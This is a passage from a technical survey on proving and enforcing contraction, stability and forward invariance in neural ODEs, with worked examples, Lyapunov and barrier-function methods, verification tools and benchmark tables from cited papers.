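where x* is the chosen equilibrium, α is a positive constant, and K and S are networks that output matrices. The name "extended linearisation" refers to the form of f, which looks like a linear system whose matrix changes with the state. The antisymmetric part S − Sᵀ allows rotation.

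Only the symmetric part of A affects the distance to the equilibrium. The squared distance |x − x*|² changes at the rate 2(x − x*)ᵀA(x)(x − x*), which is at most −2α|x − x*|². Every trajectory therefore approaches x* at least as fast as exp(−αt).

This proves convergence to one point, but not that any two trajectories approach each other at that rate. The system in the counterexample above also has this form, with α = 1 and the equilibrium at the origin. Every trajectory approaches the origin at rate 1 or faster, but nearby trajectories around (6, 1) can separate at first. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model need not contract in Euclidean distance. They use a theorem which shows that, on any bounded region around the equilibrium, the model contracts in some state-dependent metric. The model can be trained and run without computing this metric, but then the overshoot constant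 is unknown, so the theorem gives no numerical bound on how far the outputs of two similar inputs can differ at a finite time T.

Both groups tested their methods on a standard set of handwritten curves. They made the task harder by stacking four two-dimensional curves into one eight-dimensional movement. The table shows how far the learned paths deviated from the demonstrations, so lower is better. The two papers scale the error differently, so only numbers from the same paper can be compared.

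| Method | 2D, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues | 8D, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues | 2D, Jaffe and colleagues | 8D, Jaffe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclideanizing flow | 0.72 | 10.22 | 1.05 | 2.66 |
| Imitation flow | 0.80 | 4.69 | – | – |
| SEDS | 1.60 | 4.85 | – | – |
| Stable deep dynamics | – | – | 0.37 | 5.26 |
| Integrated Jacobian | 1.37 | 2.28 | 0.59 | 5.04 |
| Extended linearisation | – | – | 0.12 | 1.52 |

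The first four methods guarantee convergence to a target but not contraction. Each paper's own method did best in eight dimensions, but the papers disagree about the two methods they both tested. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues found that Euclideanizing flow did better than the integrated Jacobian in two dimensions and much worse in eight. Jaffe and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. They couldn't get the integrated-Jacobian method's original two-stage training to work, so they trained its parts together, which may explain some of the difference. The results probably depend on the training set-up at least as much as on the construction.

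Extended linearisation had its clearest advantage on simulated two-link pendulums, where its error was 0.03, compared with 1.35 for the integrated Jacobian. Pendulums oscillate as they settle, which a system with a symmetric Jacobian can't do.

Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues also used seven demonstrations to teach a seven-joint robot arm to draw a wave. When they pushed the arm off course, it recovered and finished the drawing. But the integral makes the method slow. One step took 1.2 milliseconds in two dimensions and 41 milliseconds in eight.

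It is still unclear how much accuracy is lost by imposing these guarantees. The comparisons in the table are with other stable models. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues trained an ordinary network and an unconstrained neural ODE on the same kind of data, but compared them with their own model only in plots. In those plots, all the models followed the demonstrations, and only the unconstrained ones behaved erratically away from them.

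### Controlling a system with unknown equations

A model built to contract is a poor choice if the real system doesn't contract, because it can't reproduce the behaviour that a controller has to correct. Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, therefore train the model first, then check its weights with a matrix inequality.

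Yin and colleagues record states and velocities with the controls switched off and fit dx/dt = Ax + N(x), where N is a network. If the weights satisfy the inequality, the fitted model contracts. Trajectories of the real system then converge to a neighbourhood of its unknown equilibrium, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the error of the fit. If the weights don't satisfy the inequality, they add a controller with two parts: linear feedback that makes the system contract, and a network that counteracts the nonlinear part of the model. They illustrate the approach with two examples.

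For this guarantee, Yin and colleagues also assume that there is a region that trajectories of the fitted model never leave. The inequality has to hold only for the activation slopes that occur in that region. The guarantee also requires a bound on the fitting error throughout the region, but the training data show the error only at the measured states.

### What a contracting model cannot represent

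If the vector field doesn't change with time, a contracting model has exactly one equilibrium, as the previous section showed, and no self-sustained cycles. Two points moving around a cycle would be the same distance apart after every full turn, but contraction requires that distance to shrink. So a contracting model can't keep oscillating without an outside signal, and it can't store a choice between two options indefinitely. The single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) can store such a choice because it has two stable equilibria.

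Over a finite time, however, contraction need not exclude any input–output function that a neural ODE can compute. Suppose y follows a vector field g(t, y) with Lipschitz constant L. The rescaled state x = exp(−kt) y then obeys

dx/dt = −kx + exp(−kt) g(t, exp(kt) x).

The exponentials cancel in the new model's Jacobian, leaving −kI plus the Jacobian of g. If k is greater than L, the new model contracts at a rate of at least k − L. A read-out that multiplies the final state by exp(kT) recovers the original output exactly.

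Rescaling makes the model contract but doesn't make its output any less sensitive to the input, because the read-out reverses all the shrinking. For the single unit, L is 1, so k = 2 is enough for contraction, but at T = 15 the read-out would have to multiply the state by about 10 trillion. A useful guarantee for a classifier therefore has to limit the read-out as well as the flow.

For models that run indefinitely, there are several partial ways around the restriction to one equilibrium.

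A time-varying input can keep the model oscillating, which it can't do by itself. The input can also select the task. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues extend their method by conditioning the vector field on information such as the target position or a picture of an object, so each task has its own equilibrium. But something outside the model has to store which task is active, because the effect of past inputs on a contracting model gradually fades.

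Learned coordinate changes allow more varied trajectories. Jaffe and colleagues' basic model can't represent trajectories that first move away from the equilibrium, such as some of those in the linear system with matrix [[−1, 4], [0, −1]]. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4, like the weighting in the previous section, turns the matrix into [[−1, 1], [0, −1]], which the basic model can represent. In their full method, a network learns a smooth, invertible coordinate change together with the dynamics. Distances can then grow temporarily, by at most a factor of the largest stretch of the coordinate change times the largest stretch of its inverse. However, a coordinate change can't create a second equilibrium.

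Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues instead learn the dynamics in a latent space with fewer dimensions than the data, then map the result back with a decoder that never sends two latent states to the same point. In eight dimensions this halved the time per step, and it let them model a tennis forehand recorded in 44 dimensions. But contraction in the latent space applies only to states that the decoder can produce. If a robot starts elsewhere, the method first moves it to one of these states, and that movement need not contract. Jaffe and colleagues keep the number of dimensions the same to avoid this problem.

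We can also require contraction only within a region. The single unit contracts within the region above 1 and within the region below −1, so it keeps both of its stable equilibria. Jaffe and colleagues suggest regional contraction as a future extension. They also mention transverse contraction, in which differences shrink in every direction except along the motion. This allows a cycle, because two states on the cycle can stay apart while all other trajectories approach it.

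Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues change the velocity near an obstacle so that a robot steers around it, and report that the changed system still contracts. *Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations* (2025) presents another method intended to preserve contraction. But no method can make all of the space around an obstacle contract to one target. In the plane, if every trajectory reached the target without touching the obstacle, the flow would shrink a loop drawn around the obstacle to a single point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. Trajectories from some starting states must therefore fail to reach the target, and a proof of contraction has to exclude those states.

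## How is the stability of an equilibrium proved or enforced?

Contraction requires the distance between every pair of trajectories to shrink, and many useful models do not meet that condition. Stability concerns only how each trajectory behaves relative to an equilibrium, so it is often provable when contraction is not. The usual proof finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the model reaches equilibrium. For the two-unit network in the first section, that quantity was the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|.

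### Lyapunov's theorem

Suppose the equilibrium is at the origin. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions in a region around the origin:

1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 at every other state.
3. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. Lyapunov's theorem states that if a continuously differentiable V meets these conditions, the origin is asymptotically stable. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, use a version that also gives a speed. If V lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|² and falls at a rate of at least αV, then

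|x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) exp(−αt/2) |x(0)|.

For the two-unit network, take V = |x|²/2, whose gradient is x. Then

dV/dt = −x₁² − x₂² + 0.5x₁tanh(x₁) + 0.3x₂tanh(x₂) + 0.4x₁tanh(x₂) + 0.2x₂tanh(x₁).

Since tanh(x) has the same sign as x and is never larger in size,

dV/dt ≤ −0.5x₁² − 0.7x₂² + 0.6|x₁||x₂|.

The matrix of this quadratic expression, [[−0.5, 0.3], [0.3, −0.7]], has a largest eigenvalue of about −0.284. V falls at a rate of at least 0.284|x|² at every state, so |x(t)| ≤ exp(−0.284t)|x(0)|. The Euclidean contraction rate, also 0.284, gives the same bound if one of the two trajectories stays at the origin. In the sign-flipped network, the last two terms of dV/dt have opposite signs and partly cancel, which gives a rate of 0.376.

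A quadratic V always works for a stable linear system, but there is no general recipe for nonlinear ones. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use this system as a test case:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

Every trajectory of this system converges to the origin, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. The non-polynomial function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is a Lyapunov function there.

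This V proves where trajectories end, but not whether two of them stay close on the way. From (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 at t = 2.3 before it starts to fall. V drops from 105 to 19 over the same time because the logarithm in V grows much more slowly than x₁. A second trajectory that starts 0.1 away, at (10.1, 10), is about 81 away from the first at t = 2.3.

### Which starting states converge

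Often V meets the conditions only in some region. This doesn't prove that every trajectory that starts there converges, because a trajectory may leave the region while V is still falling. Suppose we had checked V for the system above only in the box where both coordinates are between −10 and 10. The trajectory from the corner (10, 10) leaves this box immediately, and the check doesn't cover what happens next.

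A set of the form {V < c} avoids this problem if it is bounded and lies inside the region we checked. A trajectory would have to reach V = c to leave the set, but V only decreases along trajectories. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore converges to the equilibrium, so the set is part of the region of attraction.

The region proved with a Lyapunov function V may be only a small part of the true region of attraction. For example, the single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) has a stable equilibrium at about 1.915, and its region of attraction is every x above 0. With V = (x − 1.915)²/2, the sets {V < c} are intervals centred on 1.915. The largest one that stays above 0 ends at about 3.83, so the proof does not cover starting points above 3.83, even though they all converge to the equilibrium.

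### Projecting the vector field

It is hard to find a V for a given f, so Manek and Kolter change f to suit V. They train two networks together. One proposes a velocity f̂(x), and the other computes V(x). The model then uses the velocity closest to f̂ that satisfies

∇V·f ≤ −αV.

If f̂ already satisfies the condition, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the shortest correction is along ∇V, so f = f̂ − s∇V for some number s. We need just enough correction to reach equality:

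∇V·(f̂ − s∇V) = −αV, so s = (∇V·f̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

One formula covers both cases:

f = f̂ − ∇V ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

The correction doesn't affect motion along the level surfaces of V, so the state can still circle the equilibrium as it approaches. The condition holds at every state for any weights, so even an untrained model converges.

The formula divides by |∇V|², so ∇V must be nonzero everywhere except at the origin. Manek and Kolter use an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of x because the weights between its hidden layers are nonnegative and its activations are convex and non-decreasing. They shift this function so that V(0) = 0 and add a small multiple of |x|², which leaves the origin as the only minimum.

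The projected vector field can still fail to be Lipschitz at the origin. Let V = |x|²/2, α = 1 and f̂ = (1, 0) everywhere near the origin. States slightly to the left of the origin already move towards it fast enough, so the projection doesn't change their velocity. Trajectories starting at (−0.1, 0) and (−0.2, 0) both reach the origin by t = 0.2 and can't leave, so two inputs have the same output, which is impossible for a Lipschitz vector field. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* warns that projections of this kind can lose the Lipschitz property near the equilibrium. Its model avoids the problem partly by subtracting f̂(0) from the proposed velocity.

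Manek and Kolter tested their method on simulated damped pendulums. With eight links and about 1,000 time steps, the errors of both their stable model and an ordinary network grew at first, but the stable model's error later fell while the ordinary network's kept growing. They also generated video by running the model on a 320-number code for each frame. The unconstrained version soon diverged and produced a still image, while the stable version kept producing realistic frames for much longer. But an exact solution of a stable model approaches a single point, so its video must eventually stop moving too.

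### When the process is not stable

Forcing a model to be stable makes it wrong if the process that produced the data isn't stable. Suppose f̂ matches the single unit −x + 2 tanh(x) exactly, and we apply the projection with V = x²/2 and α = 0.2. Wherever |x| is below about 2.2, the projection replaces the velocity with −0.1x. The real unit stays at 1.9 if it starts there, but the model drifts to 0. More data or a different V won't help, because every model in this class sends all states to the origin.

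*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* proposes a projection for processes in which only some starts converge. It sets the rate of change of V to

∇V·f = −|∇V| ω(x)(1 − V²),

where ω is a learned function that is positive away from the origin. V falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises beyond that. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly {V < 1}, and training adjusts this boundary whenever an observed trajectory crosses it.

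The paper compares this model with Manek and Kolter's globally stable model on two-dimensional systems. One is a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, in which only trajectories that start inside a closed curve converge. With strong nonlinearity, the median relative error was 0.078 for the new model and 0.653 for the globally stable one. The mean errors were much closer, at 0.524 and 0.571, because the new model predicted some trajectories badly. On a two-machine power system, the globally stable model did better, with a median error of 0.002 against 0.014. A small change to that system's vector field would make all its trajectories converge, so forcing them to converge reduces accuracy only slightly.

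The region {V < 1} is exact for the learned model but only an estimate for the real process. In the power system, about 3% of the tested states in the region don't converge.

Another variant, from *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), adjusts weights instead of velocities. It changes the last-layer weights of a robot movement model only as much as needed for V to fall at the required rate.

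### Using the training loss as V

A classifier's user wants the right answer and doesn't care which internal state produces it. Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, therefore use the training loss as V. For an input with label y, V(x) is the loss that the read-out would incur if the model stopped at state x. They train the model so that

dV/dt ≤ −κV,

which means that the answer keeps improving as the model runs. The penalty at each sampled state and time is max(0, ∇V·f + κV). One version of the training samples states at random and so needs no differential-equation solver. In 100 dimensions, 500 samples per step were enough.

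Every run starts from the same state, and the picture enters the vector field as a fixed input. Each picture therefore has its own vector field and equilibrium, so the classes stay separate when the runs converge.

The required κ is modest. If the model starts by giving ten classes equal probability, the initial loss is ln 10, about 2.30. The correct class has a probability above one half when the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69. The condition guarantees such a probability at T = 1 if κ is above about 1.2.

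However, the theorem requires the average penalty to be exactly zero, and even then it covers only the training examples. A low penalty at sampled states does not prove stability, because a violation in a tiny region between them can determine the outcome for a large share of inputs. Suppose a one-dimensional model follows dx/dt = −x except between 0.97 and 1.03, where a narrow bump makes the velocity positive at x = 1. Samples at 0.95 and 1.05 show no violation, but every trajectory that starts above 1.03 gets stuck just above 1 instead of converging to 0.

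In the 2022 experiments, this training lowered a neural ODE's test error on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 17.2%. It also lowered the error from 75.7% to 59.0% under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. But on a second architecture, trained with coarse time steps, the error under attack rose from 88.8% to 91.0%.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also derive a robustness guarantee, using the same reasoning as the disturbance bound for contracting models. If altering the picture adds at most d to dV/dt, the final loss is at most

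exp(−κ)V(0) + (d/κ)(1 − exp(−κ)),

and the answer stays correct while this is below ln 2. The value of d depends on the model's Lipschitz constant. For deep image networks, provable values of that constant are usually too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### Conditions on the weights

Mei, Zheng and Li (2024), in *ControlSynth Neural ODEs*, guarantee convergence through conditions on the weights. Their vector field adds a linear part, M sub-networks and an input u that varies with time:

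dx/dt = A₀x + A₁f₁(W₁x) + … + A_M f_M(W_M x) + g(u(t)).

The two-unit network has this form, with A₀ = −I, a single sub-network and no input. The theorem assumes that the activation functions are increasing, pass through zero and satisfy some further bounds, and that solutions exist for all time. If a set of linear matrix inequalities involving the weights has a solution, the model has one bounded trajectory for each input signal, and all others converge to it. The proof applies a Lyapunov function to the difference between two trajectories, so the result is closer to contraction than to stability of a fixed point, but it gives no convergence rate.

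In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary neural ODE and a second-order one, all with nearly equal numbers of parameters. On a simulated neuron, their model's mean squared error was 0.78, against 1.55 for the ordinary model and 0.74 for the second-order one. On shallow-water waves, it was 0.041, against 0.071 for the ordinary model.

These results measure accuracy, which is no evidence that the trained weights satisfy the inequalities. Getting the guarantee requires checking the inequalities after training or enforcing them during it. The experiments also don't match the theorem, which compares runs with the same input. In the experiments, a second network generates the input term, starting from the model's initial state, so runs with different initial states receive different inputs.

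### Searching for counterexamples

If f is already fixed, as in a trained neural ODE, a common approach is to let a network propose V and a separate program check it:

1. Sample states and train V to meet Lyapunov's conditions at those states.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and train V again.
4. If the search proves that there are none, stop.

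This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Without the search for counterexamples, a candidate can look much better than it is. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) reports training runs without the counterexample stage for a cart with a pole and for a flying robot. All passed a check on simulated trajectories, but none passed either of the other two checks.

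Some checkers use a general-purpose logic solver, which searches for a violation up to a numerical tolerance. Others compute bounds over whole regions, as the verifier α,β-CROWN does in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on such bounds instead of on counterexamples, which makes the final check easier. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple interval bounds often prove nothing on large regions, and tightens them using limits on higher derivatives.

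Yarbrough and colleagues simplify the check by using a ReLU network for V, which divides the region into pieces and is linear on each. For example, the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| divides a square around the origin into four triangles. On the triangle where x₁ is largest, V = x₁. To confirm that V is positive there, we only need its values at the triangle's corners. Because dV/dt is f₁(x) on this triangle, the verifier has to bound only the vector field, not a combination of two networks. For the two-unit network, f₁ is at most −0.1x₁ there, so V falls.

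### The gap around the equilibrium

All these checks become difficult near the equilibrium, because the rate at which V decreases approaches zero there. With V = |x|²/2, the proven rate of decrease for the two-unit network is 0.284|x|², which is only about 0.0000003 at a distance of 0.001 from the origin. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 can't confirm this decrease anywhere within about 0.06 of the origin.

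Tools therefore exclude a small region around the equilibrium. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this to avoid numbers too small for a computer to represent. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, this region has a radius of about 0.01 in LyZNet, 0.0001 in FOSSIL and 0.000001 in their own tool, Hyperlyve. Their piecewise linear V helps because it can fall in proportion to the distance from the origin, while a quadratic V falls in proportion to the squared distance.

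If the proof leaves a hole around the equilibrium, it no longer establishes asymptotic stability, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also points out. Trajectories that stay in the checked region reach the smallest set {V ≤ c} that contains the hole and remain there, but they could still circle the equilibrium forever inside that set. A separate local proof can rule this out, for example by showing that the Jacobian's logarithmic norm is negative throughout a small ball that contains the set.

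### How large a system the search can handle

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with FOSSIL, LyZNet and a two-stage method that uses α,β-CROWN. The table gives average times in seconds for runs that succeeded, with a limit of one hour per run:

| System | Dimensions | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system above | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
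| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system, stable settings | 3 | timed out | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | timed out | timed out | error | 3,194 |
| Epidemic on a network | 6 | 111 | – | – | 8 |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | timed out | – | – | 77 |

Hyperlyve's developers made the comparison, and the tools used candidate networks of different sizes. The tools also checked different properties, since LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve checks that V decreases throughout a given box. For the polynomial system, the trajectory starting at (10, 10) leaves that box, so the check doesn't prove that every trajectory starting in the box converges.

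The number of dimensions explains only part of the running time. The four-dimensional robot arm took about 40 times as long as the ten-dimensional epidemic model. The arm's vector field includes a controller with four layers of 64 units, whereas the epidemic model's vector field is a short formula. A neural ODE is more like the robot arm, because its vector field is a network.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method for ruling out all counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case. For a neural ODE with dozens of dimensions, building stability in is therefore more realistic than searching for a proof after training.

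## Can a neural ODE be proved never to leave a safe set?

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The sets {V < c} in the previous section are forward invariant because V only decreases along trajectories. Many safety requirements need only forward invariance. For example, a self-balancing vehicle has to stay upright, but its state doesn't have to settle at an equilibrium.

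### Nagumo's condition

Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. According to a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, the set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity never points outward on the boundary:

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The theorem needs unique solutions. The section on continuity gave dx/dt = 2√|x| as an example without them. Under this equation, the set of all x ≤ 0 passes the test, but a solution at 0 can still leave the set. The gradient ∇h must also be nonzero on the boundary. If we described the same set by h(x) = −x³, the gradient at 0 would be zero, and even dx/dt = 1 would pass, although its solutions leave the set.

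The state of the two-unit network can't leave the box in which both coordinates are between −1 and 1, because the velocity points inward on every side. On the side x₁ = 1, the velocity of x₁ is at most −1 + 0.9 tanh(1), or about −0.31. On the side x₂ = 1, the velocity of x₂ is at most −0.62. On the opposite sides, these velocities are at least 0.31 and 0.62. The same bounds hold for the sign-flipped network.

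A trajectory can leave the box only by crossing its boundary, and the condition rules out a crossing at any time. Checking the boundary therefore covers all future time without solving the equation. A simulation covers only the starting states tried and the time simulated. Suppose a state starts at 0 and drifts upward at a speed of 0.01, and the safe limit is 1. A simulation up to t = 50 ends at 0.5 and misses the crossing at t = 100. The boundary check detects the problem because the velocity at x = 1 points outward.

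If the check fails at a boundary point, the model may still be safe in use, because trajectories may not reach that point before time T.

Many methods use a stronger condition that applies throughout the set:

∇h·f ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it does. With α(h) = ah, for example, h can't fall faster than exp(−at), so it never reaches zero. A function h that meets this condition is a barrier function.

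### Some safe sets cannot be invariant

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) give an example of a safe set that no controller can make invariant. An object has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and a controller applies a force F:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = F.

Suppose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), the object is at its position limit and still moving outward. The force changes the position only through the velocity, so the object crosses the limit however hard the controller brakes.

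With F = −2x₁ − 3x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ decays at rate 1 and x₁ + x₂ decays at rate 2, so the tilted set where both are between −½ and ½ is invariant. In this set, the object can be far from the centre only if it isn't moving outward too fast.

### FI-ODE on a self-balancing vehicle

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train a neural ODE to keep a chosen set invariant, then prove that it does. The set has the form {V ≤ c}, where V is a Lyapunov function, so V must not rise on the boundary V = c.

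They also want the set to stay invariant if something in the model is slightly wrong. Write u for the quantity that may be wrong, such as the physical constants of a machine. If u changes by at most ε, the velocity changes by at most εL_f, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to u. The gradient of V is never longer than V's own Lipschitz constant L_V, so the rate of change of V shifts by at most εL_V L_f. It is therefore enough that

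∇V·f ≤ −εL_V L_f

everywhere on the boundary. In the two-unit box, V is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. If u is a disturbance added to the velocities, both constants are 1 in the maximum norm, so the box tolerates disturbances of up to 0.31 in each unit.

The main test was a simulated segway, with tilt, speed and tilt rate as its state. The vector field combines known equations of motion with a small neural network that controls the vehicle. Huang and colleagues used V = xᵀPx, trained P and the controller together, and took {V ≤ 0.15} as the safe set. L_f is hard to bound for this combination, so they proved directly that V decreases over time on the set's boundary whenever all 11 physical constants are within 2% of their nominal values.

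Training uses the LyaNet penalty from the previous section, with two changes. It concentrates its samples on the boundary of the safe set, and it shifts the sampled states and constants in the direction that makes the penalty worse. A proof then has to cover the states between samples:

1. Lay a grid with spacing r over the state space. Every boundary point is then within ½r√n of some grid point, where n is the number of dimensions.
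2. Keep the grid points whose √V differs from √c by at most ½r√(nλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. Since √V changes by at most √λ per unit of distance, the small boxes around these points cover the whole boundary.
3. Bound ∇V·f over each small box, using either a Lipschitz constant or linear bounds from the verifier CROWN.
4. If every bound is negative, the set is invariant. Otherwise, try a finer grid where the bounds failed.

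The table shows how many trajectories from 1,000 adversarially chosen starts stayed in the safe set:

| Training | Nominal constants | Adversarial constants | Proof, nominal | Proof, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0% | 50.4% | no | no |
| LyaNet penalty | 90.2% | 52.6% | no | no |
| With boundary sampling | 100% | 68.9% | yes | no |
| With adversarial training | 100% | 97.8% | yes | no |
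| With both | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |

The controller with boundary sampling alone was proved to stay in the safe set for the nominal constants, but 31% of its trajectories left the set when the constants were off by up to 2%. The starting points and constants came from a search for failures, so 31% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The result does show that a proof may give little assurance if the model is slightly wrong.

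Proving invariance took 3 seconds for the nominal constants and 55 minutes for the 2% range, because the range needs a finer grid and a second grid over the constants.

### Classification as staying on the right side

Huang and colleagues apply the same method to image classifiers by treating the picture as u. The state is a list of class probabilities, and every run starts with all classes equally likely. For a picture of class y, they define

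V = 1 − (probability of y − largest other probability).

The model's answer is correct while V is below 1. The starting state is a tie between all classes, so V = 1 and the state lies on the boundary of the correct region. If V decreases over time at every point on the boundary, the state immediately enters the correct region and never leaves it.

The probabilities must stay nonnegative and add up to 1. The model ensures this by replacing the network's proposed velocity with the closest one that meets two conditions. The velocity's entries must sum to zero, which keeps the total constant, and each probability must satisfy a barrier condition, which stops it from going below zero. *PerFlow* (2026) uses the same idea for any linear constraint Ax = p. If the velocity f satisfies Af = 0 wherever Ax = p, a trajectory that starts on the constraint stays on it.

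L_V is √2 here, and layers with orthogonal weight matrices keep L_f at 1. To withstand any change to the picture with Euclidean norm up to ε, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 1.41ε on the boundary. The results are from 2022:

| Images and radius ε | Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz-MonDEQ | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
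| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Lipschitz-MonDEQ | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE without boundary sampling | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE without Lipschitz limit | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Lipschitz-MonDEQ | 66.66% | 50.51% | below 7.37% |

Lipschitz-MonDEQ and Semi-MonDEQ certify a related type of model whose output is an equilibrium. Semi-MonDEQ certified 99% on MNIST at radius 0.1, but it was so slow that the result covers only 100 test images. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94%, so the result doesn't show that Semi-MonDEQ beats FI-ODE, which certified 95.75% on all 10,000 images.

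The radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows one pixel to change by 0.1, or all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to change by about 0.004 each.

On CIFAR-10, the model without a Lipschitz limit was the most accurate, both on clean pictures and under attack, but its certified accuracy was zero. The bounds between grid points were too loose to prove anything, so the zero doesn't mean that every picture is easy to attack.

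The grid is the main obstacle to larger problems. For classification, it consists of the boundary points whose probabilities are multiples of 1/N. With N = 40, there are 220 such points for four classes and 41 million for ten. A coarser grid gives worse results. With Lipschitz bounds on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 33% for N = 40, 27% for N = 30 and zero for N = 20. CROWN raised the N = 40 figure to 42%, but took 240 seconds instead of 2.8.

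### Changing the weights while the model runs

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces invariance propagation, which enforces a barrier condition during each run instead of proving that the trained weights meet it. If the last layer is linear, the velocity, and therefore the condition, depends linearly on that layer's weights. At each solver step, a quadratic program (an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly) finds the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the condition.

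For example, take the single unit dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x), trained with w = 2, and suppose x must not exceed 1.5. With h = 1.5 − x and α(h) = h, the condition becomes

−x + w tanh(x) ≤ 1.5 − x,

so w may be at most 1.5/tanh(x). For positive x, this has no effect until x reaches about 0.97. From there the program gradually lowers w, to 1.66 at the limit, and the state approaches 1.5 without crossing it. With w fixed at 2, it would have settled at 1.9.

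Weights in hidden layers affect the velocity nonlinearly. Xiao and colleagues therefore make these weights follow a linear differential equation and choose its input, which again gives a linear condition. They can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust an external input to the model.

The researchers imposed 34 limits, taken from the range of the data, on a model of a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The ordinary neural ODE violated these limits, but the modified one didn't, and its prediction error was slightly lower (2.13 against 2.17). In 100 driving tests with noisy laser-scanner data, the ordinary model had a safety score of −17.3 and the modified model scored 1.8, where a negative score means unsafe. A conventional safety filter scored 24.6, but it kept the car unnecessarily far from the best path.

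The trained network has this guarantee only when it runs with the program. The guarantee also depends on the step length, because the theorem requires the condition to hold at all times, but the program updates the weights only at each step. If the single unit kept the weight calculated at x = 1, it would cross 1.5 after about 1.25 units of time. The computation for each update grows with the cube of the number of adjustable weights.

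### Proofs without a boundary grid

Harapanahalli and Coogan replace the grid with one evaluation of a bounding system like the one in the section on order preservation. If no lower side of the box moves down and no upper side moves up, the box is invariant. The two-unit box passes this test for both the original and the flipped network.

For tilted sets, the method adds combinations of the state variables as extra coordinates. Training can penalise wrong signs directly, and the method has handled systems with more than 50 state variables. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so an invariant set can fail it when the bounds on a side are loose.

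A barrier function that is itself a neural network is harder to check, because the condition involves the network's gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the logic solver with linear bounds and reports that this works for much larger networks.

Other recent models have an invariant set by design. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses a smooth, invertible map from the safe set to a ball, and the safe set stays invariant for any start and goal inside it. Such a map can't remove a hole, so the safe set can't completely surround an obstacle.

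Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, build the vector field from a learned energy H:

dz/dt = (S − R)∇H + Gu,

where S is antisymmetric, R has no negative eigenvalues, and u is an external input. The S term moves the state without changing its energy, so

dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

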